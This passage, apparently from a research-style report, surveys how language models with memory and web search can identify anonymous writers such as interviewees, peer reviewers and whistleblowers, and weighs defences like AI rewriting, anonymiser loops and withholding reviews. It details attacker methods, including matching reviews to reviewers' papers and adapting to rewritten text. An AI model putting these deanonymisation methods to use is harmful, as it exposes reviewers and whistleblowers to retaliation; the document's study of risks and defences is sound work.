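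That estimate is very uncertain. Out of a million targets, 100 would have a match, and 9% recall would give nine right names. For 90% precision, the system could give only one wrong name across the other 999,900. But the experiment included only 5,000 targets without a match, and even one wrong name among them would imply about 200 per million. The system must therefore have given no name for any of the 5,000. That could happen by chance even if the true error rate were 3 in 5,000, which would produce about 600 wrong names per million targets, along with the nine right ones.

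### What search adds to memory

Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much their models relied on memory, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data. Wen and Li separated the effect of memory from that of search by running the same models with and without search.

Wen and Li began with 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to web pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini used the facts to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers and blocked search results from the original Reddit forum. Because a model wrote the interviews, only the facts in them could identify the real person, not the writing style.

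The five best configurations identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Without search, three models that anyone can download still identified 15% to 28%, so the knowledge stored in a model's weights includes facts about people as well as their writing styles.

For 22% of the interviews, Kimi K3, one of those three, searched for the right name before that name had appeared in any result, so it was checking a guess it had already made. For another 19%, it searched for the name only after seeing it in the results. When Wen and Li took search away, Kimi still identified 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second.

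Search also made Kimi give high-confidence answers more often, with hardly any change in their precision. It gave a correct, high-confidence answer for 39% of interviews with search and 12% without. An attacker who acts only on high-confidence answers would therefore identify about three times as many people.

The people a model can identify only with search are mostly those it learned little about in training. They might include a doctoral student with a page on a lab's website, or someone whose relevant work came out after the model's training ended. The risk of being identified from an old text can also grow even if models don't improve. Li points out that more of the interviewed scientists will become identifiable as they publish the projects they described.

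Finding the right page is the hard part. Once the right name had appeared in a search result, the models in Wen and Li's experiment gave the correct answer 91% of the time, but even the best configuration's searches turned up the right name for only 53% of the interviews. Professors were the easiest group, since universities and journals put their affiliations, topics and publications online. One configuration confidently named 61 of the 74 professors, all correctly. Actors were the hardest, perhaps because many actors share each film's credits.

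A search engine can't find someone who has left no public trace, and these experiments provide little evidence about such people because nearly all of the targets had public profiles or publications. The 3.4% of real interviewees whom Wen and Li could identify better indicates the risk to ordinary professionals, although a stronger model would probably have found more. An attacker with private records, such as an employer, doesn't depend on public information.

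### Search and unpublished peer reviews

No published study appears to have measured how well a model with web search can identify the writers of unpublished peer reviews. Desai and colleagues expect web access to make anonymity harder to keep, but they did not test this.

The results above don't settle how much web search would help identify reviewers. A review contains few facts about its writer's life because it mostly discusses someone else's paper. Knowing that paper's topic is not enough, since Opus 5.5 named only 2% of public reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper they had reviewed.

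Reviewers ask for particular references, mention their own field and compare the paper with methods they have used. An agent could look up who wrote those references and who uses those methods, then check the names against the conference's list of reviewers if that list is public. Searching would matter most for reviewers the model could not identify from its training data alone.

Signed public reviews would be a poor test, because an agent could find the signed copy online. Wen and Li had a similar problem with the real interviews, where 60 of the first 124 confident answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset rather than to a person or business. Confidential reviews avoid this problem, but the agent's queries could reveal parts of them to a search company. The best starting point may be the 398 reviews that six researchers gave Desai and colleagues, since their writers could consent to the experiment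 and only 19 are online, without names.

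## How far rewriting and other defences work

Wording, expertise, citations and personal facts can all reveal who wrote a text. Each available defence removes only some of these clues.

| Defence | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with AI | much of the writing style | the points made and the expertise behind them |
| Cutting self-citations | the most direct pointer to the writer | topic, style and other references |
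| Generalising facts | employers, places and career details | style and expertise |
| Withholding reviews or submissions | texts an attacker could compare | whatever a single review reveals |
| Deleting old posts | some of the pages a search could find | what existing models have already learned |

### Rewriting reviews with AI

Wang and Luo had GPT-6 Luna rewrite the reviews in their benchmark in two ways. The light version corrected grammar, spelling and punctuation and made the text clearer, but kept the wording and sentence order. The heavy version rephrased the whole review in neutral academic English, but kept every point, question and request in the same order. They then ran ECHO, their method for matching a review to the reviewer's own paper, without adjusting it for rewritten text.

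| Review | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in top ten | Content information | Style information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |

Heavy rewriting removed 60% of the style information but only 3% of the content information. The right paper still ranked in the top ten about half the time, compared with 5.3% by chance.

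The light rewrite reduced correct first choices almost as much as the heavy one, which is surprising because it hardly changed either kind of information. The bits describe only ECHO's first stage. In the second stage, a language model also looks for shared writing habits, and correcting typos and punctuation may have removed clues it relied on. This model may even have made the results worse after the rewrite, since the first stage alone ranked the right paper first for 26.5% of the original reviews.

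Desai and colleagues tested rewriting against models that name a writer from one text. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, asking it to make the style less identifiable and preserve the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the writer of each version. The table shows how often they succeeded, averaged over the two rewrites. The public reviews exclude those that the detector Pangram labelled AI-generated.

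| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Public reviews | 36% | 25% | 39% | 25% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting cut accuracy by more than 60% on the private reviews but only by about a third on the public ones. Self-citations may explain part of the gap. Among public reviews not labelled AI-generated, about one in nine cites the reviewer's own work, and a rewriter that preserves meaning will usually keep the citation. The private reviews also come from only six people, so the result depends heavily on how recognisable their wording is.

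Rewriting also gives less protection to writers whom a model rates as very familiar. Opus correctly identified the writer for 32 of the 34 stories by people it had rated this way, and still did so for an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten.

The experiment did not include Fable 5.2, the model best at naming writers, so it probably understates what an attacker can do now. It also left out the ICML reviews because rewriting them would have required a change to the study's ethics approval.

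Reviews written largely by AI seem much harder to trace to their writers. Fable named the writers of 45% of the public reviews that Pangram labelled human, 24% of those it labelled mixed, and 3.5% of those it labelled AI-generated. But these are reviews by different people, and the models may have less information about researchers who hand their reviewing to a chatbot. The reviews may also differ in content. If the chatbot came up with the criticisms, the text contains little of the reviewer's expertise or judgement that could identify them.

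### Why content survives and how attackers could adapt

A rewriter that must preserve every point in a review also has to preserve the expertise those points show. In ECHO's example, the names of the four gene-analysis tools have no synonyms, and the criticism makes no sense without them.

Wang and Luo's results also assume an attacker who does not know that the reviews have been rewritten. One who expects rewriting could make several changes:

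- give less weight to style, or retrain the weights on rewritten reviews
- put every candidate's rebuttal through the same rewriter, so that both texts have the same artificial style and the remaining differences matter more
- use a stronger model in the second stage, since the rewriting test used only Luna

Nobody appears to have tested these changes on peer reviews, so ECHO's 49.7% may be too low for a determined attacker.

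An attacker could also combine several reviews by the same person. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, point out that most rewriting tools treat each text separately. A habit too faint to notice in one rewritten text can become clear across many. They cite an experiment by Bao and Carpuat on unmodified Reddit comments, in which the top eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given 16.

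Their own method generates several versions of each text and chooses among them by considering a person's texts together. It scores a version *c* as

*L*(*c*) = *α* *s*ₚ(*c*) − (1 − *α*) *s*_c(*c*),

where *s*ₚ is how similar the resulting collection is to another collection by the same person, *s*_c is how similar it is to the closest collections by other people, and *α* sets the balance. Lower scores are better. Suppose *α* is 0.5. A version with similarities of 0.8 to the same person and 0.6 to other people scores 0.10, while one with 0.6 and 0.7 scores −0.05. The method prefers the second, because it makes the writer look less like themselves and more like someone else.

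Ma and colleagues report that this method protected blog and Reddit accounts better than earlier rewriting tools as the number of texts grew. A single reviewer would struggle to use it, because it needs other people's texts for comparison. A conference has those texts and could apply the method to all its reviews.

### Cutting self-citations

Bauersfeld and colleagues advise authors submitting to double-blind review to leave out many of their self-citations and cite more lesser-known work. Their results suggest that this would do little against software that reads the whole paper, because references add little once it has the full text. The models that Gloire and Mitra tested were given no references and still did better than chance.

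Bauersfeld and colleagues warn that software can identify authors almost as well from the first 512 words as from the full paper, partly because people rephrase their old introductions. In their largest test, however, the software was right far more often with the full text. Writing a new introduction from scratch would remove some clues, but an attacker could still use the rest of the paper.

The advice also conflicts with scholarly practice. A reader who commented on their article objected that follow-up studies have to cite the work they build on, and that adding references to confuse an algorithm is unscholarly. Reviewers need to see the earlier work to judge what is new. Authors could restore the missing references after acceptance, but the reviewers would already have made their decision without them.

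Reviewers have a better reason to avoid citing their own work, since a request to cite a particular paper is seldom essential to a review. Desai and colleagues found that Argon named the writers of 76% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work. It named the writers of 25% of reviews that did not and that Pangram had not labelled AI-generated. Removing the citation might not lower the risk to 25%, because reviewers who cite themselves may also be better known. A reviewer whose own paper is relevant could mention it privately to the editor.

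### Anonymisers that use a model as the attacker

Rewriting for style leaves personal facts in place. Older anonymisation software masks names, addresses and similar items, but it misses facts that a reader has to infer. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. If only one of the two ages is masked, a reader can still work it out from the other.

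Their alternative uses two models in a loop. The first, the attacker, tries to infer facts about the writer, such as age or location, and explains its reasoning. The second edits the passages that revealed those facts, usually by making them vaguer. The process repeats on the edited text until the attacker can infer nothing more or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy had fallen from 66.3% to 45.3%. The method targets facts about the writer, and Staab and colleagues did not study changes to writing style.

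In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to do both jobs on the user's own computer. They tested it on invented online comments labelled with eight personal attributes, including occupation, education and place of birth. The table shows results for the harder of their two test sets, where the clues lie mostly in context. Another model, GLM-5, acted as the attacker and scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the meaning remained.

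| Method | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing with Dipper | 70.7% | 0.89 |
| Two-model loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5% | 0.72 |
| Two-model loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, balanced setting | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private setting | 33.2% | 0.36 |

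Ordinary paraphrasing hardly reduced what the attacker could infer, which fits the results on rewritten reviews. The methods that did reduce it also lost much of the text's meaning. GRASP's output still reads smoothly, scoring about 0.95 for readability even at its most private setting, so a user might not notice how much meaning it has lost.

The paper's overall score partly hides this loss. The score is the relative gain in privacy minus the relative loss of usefulness, where usefulness is the average of preserved meaning, readability and freedom from invented content. GRASP's balanced setting scores 0.294 and the Gemini version 0.301. If usefulness measured only preserved meaning, GRASP would score about zero and the Gemini version about 0.13. Someone posting on a forum may accept a vaguer comment in exchange for privacy, but a review is useful only if it keeps its meaning.

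In one training experiment, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised the small model only when its training attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them, and a stronger attacker could still use them. The researchers therefore penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the model to remove the clues. An anonymised review that stays in an archive for years could fail in the same way if the edits work against today's models but not against those of a few years later.

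These tests measure whether an attacker can infer an attribute, not whether it can name the writer. The eight attributes also exclude research expertise, which is probably the most revealing fact about a reviewer. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy suits every purpose, and that balancing privacy against usefulness amounts to a risk assessment. For a reviewer, that assessment would depend on who might want to identify them and how much the criticism relies on specific details.

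### What a review loses with its details

Suppose a sea ice researcher reviews a paper on the ice's salt content. The example is invented, but brine does drain out of ice cores when researchers pull them up.

| Version | Comment |
|---|---|
| Original | "Cores lose brine when you pull them up, so the bottom ten centimetres read too fresh. We saw the same false trend off Svalbard (our 2021 paper). Please redo the analysis using only cores you cut straight away." |
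| Personal facts removed | "Cores lose brine when you pull them up, so the bottom ten centimetres read too fresh. Please redo the analysis using only cores you cut straight away." |
| Reworded | "Brine drainage during extraction is likely to lower the measured salinity near the base of each core. The authors should repeat the analysis with only those cores that they sectioned immediately." |
| Specialist detail removed | "The sampling procedure may have biased some measurements. The authors should consider this." |

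The first edit removes the clues most likely to identify the reviewer and little that the authors need. They lose the evidence that this error has misled someone before, but they still know what is wrong and how to check it. The rewording then hides the reviewer's phrasing without changing what the authors need to do.

The last edit makes the comment nearly useless. The authors don't know which measurements to check, and the editor can't tell whether the problem is serious. But it is the only edit that hides the reviewer's expertise. If 400 people might have reviewed the paper and 25 of them have worked with ice cores, the third version still narrows the candidates to those 25. The vague version could have come from any of the 400, which gives the reviewer four more bits of anonymity.

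A reviewer can get some protection by writing less. Desai and colleagues found that all the models they tested were better at attributing longer texts, and that the link with length was strongest for public reviews and stories. But a shorter review has less room for specific advice.

### What venues can withhold

ECHO relies on venues that publish both reviews and submissions during reviewing, so a venue can hinder it by keeping either private until reviewing ends.

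If a venue keeps only the reviews private, authors can still run the attack on the reviews they receive. Withholding the submissions takes away their list of candidate reviewers, at least until the accepted papers appear.

Hiding only the rebuttals would help less. ECHO placed the right paper in the top ten for 63.4% of reviews when it had the title, abstract and rebuttal, and for 54.7% without the rebuttal.

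Delaying the release of reviews mainly protects reviewers during the review period, when an angry author might try to influence the decision. Releasing the reviews later is still risky. Once accepted papers carry their authors' names, matching a review to one of them gives a short list of possible reviewers, and newer models may be better at finding such matches. For lasting protection, a venue would have to keep the reviews private permanently, and a paper's authors could still give the reviews they received to a chatbot.

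Venues can also avoid releasing reviews in bulk. Zhang and Zhang's tournament depended on a bulk release, and without one an attacker would find it harder to gather several reviews by the same person. Limiting downloads would slow attackers down, though anyone who already has a copy of the reviews can keep using it. These restrictions also make reviews less available to readers, who use them to see why a paper succeeded, and to researchers, who use them to study whether peer review works.

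The editor could also merge the reviews into one report, which would mix the reviewers' wording and make it harder to tell which criticisms came from the same person. No published study appears to have tested whether a model can name the reviewers from such a report. The closest evidence is that Fable named the writers of meta-reviews less than half as often as the writers of ordinary reviews, but that measures how often it identified the person who wrote the summary, not the reviewers whose points it contains. A distinctive objection could still reveal who raised it, and merging would hide disagreements between reviewers unless the editor described them.

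### Conflict with rules on AI use

Rules on AI vary between venues, and they may restrict a reviewer who wants to use a language model to hide their style.

A ban on AI-written reviews is meant to ensure that a qualified person judges the paper. Heavy AI rewriting would break the ban even if every idea came from the reviewer. A rule that allows AI to correct language would permit something like Wang and Luo's light rewrite. That rewrite gave much of the protection against ECHO's first guess but less against its top-ten list.

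Confidentiality rules restrict what reviewers may send to outside services. A rewriting model does not need the manuscript, but the review may describe unpublished results. Sending the review to a company's model also gives that company the original wording, possibly along with the reviewer's account details. Running a model on the reviewer's own computer avoids sharing the review with a company, but would still break a ban on AI-written text. Local models may also rewrite less well. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that anonymisers that keep removing clues without weighing the harm to the text can make it useless, especially when they run on smaller local models.

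A venue could ban AI-generated judgements but allow AI rewording. That rule might be enforceable. Desai and colleagues asked Fable to judge separately who had come up with a text's ideas and who had written its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose, Fable attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time. When a model had supplied both the ideas and the prose, Fable identified the ideas as AI-generated 89% of the time. The test covered several kinds of writing, so a venue would need to check the error rates on its own reviews before accusing anyone.

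The venue could also run the rewriter on every review, using its own computers. Reviewers would not have to upload anything, and nobody would stand out for having used AI. Each reviewer would need to approve the rewritten review, because rewriters sometimes add claims that were not in the original. The editor could keep the original in case of a dispute. The rewritten review would still show the reviewer's expertise.

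### Why deleting old posts does not help much

A reviewer might delete old blog posts and forum comments to become harder to recognise. This can help against a model that searches the web, if no archive has kept a copy, but it does not change models already trained on the posts.

Taking a post offline has no effect on a model already trained on it, because the model uses its weights to recognise the writer and does not look up the post. The weights are billions of numbers, and each passage in the training data slightly changes many of them, so the developer has no separate entry for the writer to erase.

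A developer could leave the posts out when it trains its next model, but may still have an old copy in its training data. Models that people have already downloaded will keep working as before. Desai and colleagues conclude that once a model has learned to recognise someone, the writer can do nothing to remove that knowledge from the model's weights.

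## What this means for blind review, including AI safety research

Reviewers can disguise their wording, but useful criticism still shows what they know, so venues that promise anonymity will sometimes fail to provide it. The harm depends on what people do with the names they learn. Experiments have tested how knowing authors' names affects reviewers, but the best evidence on the effects of revealing reviewers' names comes from an accident at a machine-learning conference in 2025.

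### What authors lose when reviewers know who they are

*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the best-known experiment, run at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining with 500 submissions. Each paper had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. The researchers used the blinded pair's scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether a prestigious name made the other pair more likely to recommend acceptance than that quality would predict.

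The table shows that it did. The multipliers apply to odds, so the last column converts them to probabilities for a paper that would otherwise have a 20% chance of a favourable recommendation from one reviewer.

| What the reviewer could see | Odds multiplied by | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 29% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 28% |
| Top company | 2.10 | 34% |

These effect sizes are less certain than they look. Scores from two blinded reviewers measure a paper's quality only roughly, so if famous authors write better papers on average, the WSDM test can attribute to fame some of the quality that the scores missed. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) show in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the test can therefore indicate a bias that doesn't exist. They also object that the unblinded reviewers could see authors' names when bidding on papers.

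Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem in *Nobel and novice* by using a single paper throughout. A Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate had written it together, so the researchers could truthfully show either name alone, or neither. Twenty-three percent of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's. This is strong evidence that names can matter a great deal, but it comes from one finance paper and one extremely famous author.

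The effect on decisions may be smaller in ordinary use. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2022) compared scores before and after ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review for its 2018 conference. The most prestigious authors' scores fell, but their acceptance rate did not change significantly, because many of their papers had been well above the acceptance threshold.

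Language models would probably bring back this bias unevenly. They mostly recognise people with a long public record, so a reviewer who asks about every paper would learn the laureate's name but rarely the associate's. In the finance experiment, the laureate would then face the 23% rejection rate, while the associate's would stay at 48%. The associate might do worse if reviewers started to assume that an author the model can't name is obscure.

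### What reviewers lose: the ICLR leak

ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a platform that many machine-learning conferences share. According to the organisers (ICLR, 2025), they learned on the morning of 27 November 2025, while authors and reviewers were still discussing papers, that a fault in OpenReview's programming interface gave access to hidden names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend decisions) for more than 10,000 submissions, and the list was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that one person had named the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments.

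The organisers learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers almost immediately. They also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In a later retrospective, ICLR added that the threats and collusion attempts made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores, and that many of the reported cases came from outside the ICLR community.

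Nobody could tell which scores were already tainted, because the fault had existed since the start of the discussion period, about three weeks before the mass collection of names, and people had reportedly exploited it as early as 11 November. The organisers therefore froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its pre-discussion state, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended. Authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase and had to hope that the new chair would notice their argument.

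The retrospective reports that acceptance decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and the organisers take this as a sign that their response worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it can't show whether particular papers were accepted or rejected because someone pressured a reviewer.

Neither account gives the number of reviewers who received threats or bribe offers, so we can't tell from the leak how common such behaviour is. The leak does show that some people act on reviewers' names within days of getting them. But a list of names copied from the platform is far more reliable than a model's guess, and some people who would act on the list might hesitate to act on a guess.

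In other ways a model is harder for a conference to deal with. OpenReview could repair its software, and the organisers could ask websites to take the list down. When an author pastes a review into a chatbot, the conference has nothing to repair and will probably never find out.

Because of language models, a breach can now threaten anonymity even when no names leak. In January 2026 an attacker downloaded the files of about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer security conference. HotCRP, the platform that held the files, reports in *Security notice 202601* (2026) that the attacker could not see author or reviewer names. But anyone holding the files can ask a model who wrote them, and for recent papers on language processing the best model names an author nearly half the time.

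### Capability and use

The studies of language models measure what the models can do with a text, but none measured how often authors or reviewers use them to identify people during a real review. A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that this is rare, because venues cannot see private queries.

How much this harms authors depends on how many reviewers ask a model who wrote the paper. Suppose one in ten does, and the model correctly names a famous author half the time. If reviewers who learn the name react as strongly as in the finance experiment, the rejection rate for famous authors' papers would fall by 25 points in one review out of twenty, or 1.25 points on average. If every reviewer asked, the average drop would be 12.5 points.

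For reviewers, a low rate of use is less comforting, because one hostile author can do serious damage. Every co-author also gets to read the reviews. If each of 30 co-authors has an independent 2% chance of asking a model who wrote one, the chance that at least one of them asks is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

A conference could estimate the rate of use without asking anyone to confess. In a randomised-response survey, each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person has done it, but if 54% of a large group answer "yes", about 8% of the group have probably done it.

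### How exposed AI safety researchers are

No published study appears to have measured how often models can name the writers of AI safety papers or reviews. Any estimate therefore relies on results from neighbouring fields, mainly the ICML 2020 reviews, where Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer 55% of the time. *Truesight*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a benchmark that would test models separately on privately recruited writers and on writers whose work is public. A similar benchmark using unpublished reviews from consenting safety researchers would replace much of the guesswork with measurements.

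AI safety researchers are probably easier to identify than most scientists. The field is small, so an attacker starts with fewer candidates. Many of its members also argue at length on public forums such as LessWrong, often under their own names, and models are best at recognising people who write a lot online.

The direct evidence from these forums is anecdotal and mixed. In *claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong writer who claims only a minor online presence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reliably named them from two new paragraphs on a subject they had barely mentioned in public. One person who tried this had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from subject matter than from style. Opus recognised another person from a long post but not from much shorter extracts. These people chose to try it and report the result, so their success rate is weak evidence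 about the field as a whole.

Trying to identify an anonymous writer certainly takes less effort than it used to. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) reports that in 2023 its author identified anonymous users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many readers in AI safety, by exporting posts and writing stylometry software. By 2026, someone could try this by asking a chatbot one plain question.

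A paper's experiments can also reveal who wrote it. If a submission tests a model that only one company has, or describes that company's training process from the inside, reviewers can identify the laboratory without AI. The paper by Desai and colleagues is a mild academic example. It relies on confidential reviews that the conference's former programme co-chair had permission to study, so removing his name would not have hidden who was involved. A commenter on *The Forum should consider anonymizing names* makes the same point about posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can guess that an organisation's announcement or funding appeal came from its staff.

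Recognising the laboratory may be enough to bias a review. At WSDM, the largest of the three effects came from affiliation with a top company, which a reviewer can recognise without identifying any individual author. A reviewer who distrusts the company might instead be biased against the paper.

Large teams give individual authors some protection. If a paper has 40 authors, identifying the laboratory doesn't reveal who designed the weakest experiment, and edits by many people make any one person's style harder to recognize. But large teams are a risk to reviewers, because more people receive the review.

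Newcomers are harder to name because models have seen little of their work, though that protection wears off as they publish.

AI-written prose protects reviewers more than it protects authors. Models seldom identify the person behind a review that a detector labels AI-generated, but most papers still contain a lot of human writing. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports on an analysis in which only 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions were more than half AI-written. Even if AI wrote all of a paper's prose, its methods would remain recognisable.

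### An outside critic reviews a laboratory's paper

Suppose a laboratory submits a paper claiming that its monitoring system catches a model's attempts at deception. One reviewer is an independent researcher who has often argued online that tests of such systems are too easy, because the researchers who build the monitor also design the deception. The reviewer makes this objection and recommends rejection.

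Perhaps 60 people could have reviewed the paper, which is 5.9 bits of uncertainty. If only six of them have made this objection before, an author who knows the field can reduce that to 2.6 bits without considering writing style. A model that recognises the reviewer's style might then narrow the six to one name.

The critic's opinion of the method was already public, so identifying them as the reviewer reveals only that they acted on that opinion and how harshly. That can still hurt the critic in a field where the laboratory may be a future employer or the only source of access to the model they want to study. A critic who expects to be recognised may soften the recommendation or decline the review, and the editor would not know that fear of exposure had removed the most informed objection.

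The other five are also at risk. An argument that one person made famous will appear in other people's reviews, and a model may credit it to that person. The laboratory's staff could then blame someone who never saw the paper.

The critic can reduce the risk somewhat by leaving out phrases from their own posts and describing a specific test that the paper should add. An editor could help by restating the objection in their own words and making a response to it a condition of acceptance. Neither step would help much if the authors can already guess who would raise the objection.

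### A laboratory employee reviews a rival's paper

When a company's employee reviews a rival's paper, each side may be able to identify the other. The employee may recognise the rival's work from the size of its experiments or the tools it describes, and would then know that a favourable review helps a competitor's reputation. Blind review no longer prevents that knowledge from influencing them. A rule that bars people from reviewing their own institution's papers would not cover this case.

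The employee's knowledge can help identify them. For example, they might write that the reported effect disappears with much longer training. If only 30 of the field's 200 possible reviewers work somewhere that could have run that experiment, the sentence reduces the uncertainty about who wrote the review from 7.6 bits to 4.9. The rival might not care which of the 30 wrote it, because it has already learned that a competitor probably ran the experiment and how it turned out.

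The reviewer can support the criticism well by disclosing an employer's unpublished result, or make a vaguer criticism that the authors can dismiss. They could also ask the authors to run the longer training themselves, which conveys the concern without the evidence. Models have probably been trained on less text by staff who write mostly internally than by a prolific forum critic, so the employee's laboratory may be easier to identify than their name.

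Exposing a reviewer would have one benefit here, since it could reveal that they had marked down a rival for commercial reasons. But the editor already knows who the reviewer is and can check for that conflict without naming the reviewer to the authors.

### Whether anonymous review can survive

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks blind review can't keep reviewers anonymous. In an article that Weinberg quotes, published after the one about her own experiments, she argues that only a few people could have written any given review, and that quirks of style are enough to tell them apart.

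The first half of Piper's argument is sound. ECHO offers some support for the second half because it matched reviews to the reviewers' own papers, but its success came more from expertise than from style. No published study appears to have given a current model a confidential review and a realistic list of the people who might have written it. Piper reports that Claude and ChatGPT recognised even a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, but her case is unusual because she has published far more than most reviewers.

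A commenter on Weinberg's article replies that blind review in philosophy already depends partly on honour. Authors present their papers at conferences and post drafts online, so a determined reviewer could nearly always identify them. Many choose not to look because it would go against the spirit of the system.

This is a reasonable defence of authors' anonymity but a much weaker one of reviewers' anonymity, as the ICLR leak showed. An editor chooses the reviewers and can stop using one who behaves badly, but the people who want to unmask a reviewer include disappointed authors and outsiders. Weinberg himself doubts that academics will be content to rely on the restraint of curious authors. People may also have behaved honourably partly because looking took effort, and it no longer does.

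### Rules against unmasking

After the leak, conferences made the existing norm explicit. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* treats exploiting or sharing the leaked reviewer information as a serious violation. ACL, the main association for research on language processing, threatens offenders with suspended accounts, rejection without review and multi-year bans. ICML promised to update its policy on peer-review conduct and doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for security audits.

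Rules against identifying reviewers are hard to enforce. A venue can punish someone who publishes a reviewer's name or sends a threat, but it can't see a private query to a language model, and a conference ban won't deter someone who never planned to attend. The NeurIPS and ACL statements are about leaked information, so an author might argue that they don't cover a chatbot's guess. A rule that also forbids trying to identify a reviewer by any other means would close that gap and probably deter some people who have a career in the field to lose.

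### Signed review

If anonymity is failing anyway, reviewers could sign their reviews. Everyone would then know who wrote each review, so authors wouldn't have to guess. Signing might also discourage careless or spiteful reviews.

Losing anonymity mainly hurts the reviewers with the least power. Verma (2026) writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing. They have the most reason to fear a senior author's anger. Compulsory signing would make their exposure certain, and many would presumably become more polite or refuse to review. Voluntary signing avoids this, but Weinberg expects few reviewers beyond the senior and secure to sign, so it would change little.

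Reviewers who sign some of their reviews could also make their unsigned ones easier to trace to them. A signed review published online is a sample of how that person reviews, and later models may be trained on it.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer has no career to protect, and nobody can bribe or frighten it. The volume of work gives venues another reason to be interested in AI reviewers. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and needed 28,000 people on its programme committee.

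King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest case for the quality of AI reviews. They used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors before they submit to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, once with only the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with a tailored prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion and contained about a third as many incorrect claims.

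The service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft rather than focus on whether it is good enough for a particular journal. A conference must also decide whether to accept the paper. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four models on 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all 200. Hamroun then planted one serious flaw in each article, and the models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

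A demand for major revision can be justified, since published papers have faults and human reviewers disagree too. But models' recommendations vary so much that a paper's acceptance could depend mainly on which model the venue chose. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help improve papers but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. Those reviewers would need anonymity for the same reasons as today.

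AI reviewers may also fail to protect authors, because a model that can name a paper's author from its text is not reviewing blind, even when the names are removed. King and Worthington list favouritism towards famous or senior authors among the known worries about AI reviewing. No one seems to have tested whether a model scores a paper higher because it has recognised the author. A venue could check by having the model review papers by well-known and little-known authors with the true names, with false names and with no names. If a famous author's papers scored the same with the true names as with none, but lower with false names, the model had probably recognised the author from the text.

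## What this means for anonymous whistleblowers

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at the organisation they work for, usually to a manager, a regulator or a journalist, and often without giving a name. An employer trying to identify the source starts with much better information than an author trying to identify a reviewer. The employer can list the people who had access to the facts, and it has years of their emails, chat messages and logs of the files they opened.

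If a whistleblower has published nothing, a stranger with a chatbot probably won't be able to identify them, because the model has never learned how they write. But an employer can give the model samples of their writing.

OpenAI reportedly already uses a model to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. The security team gives the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

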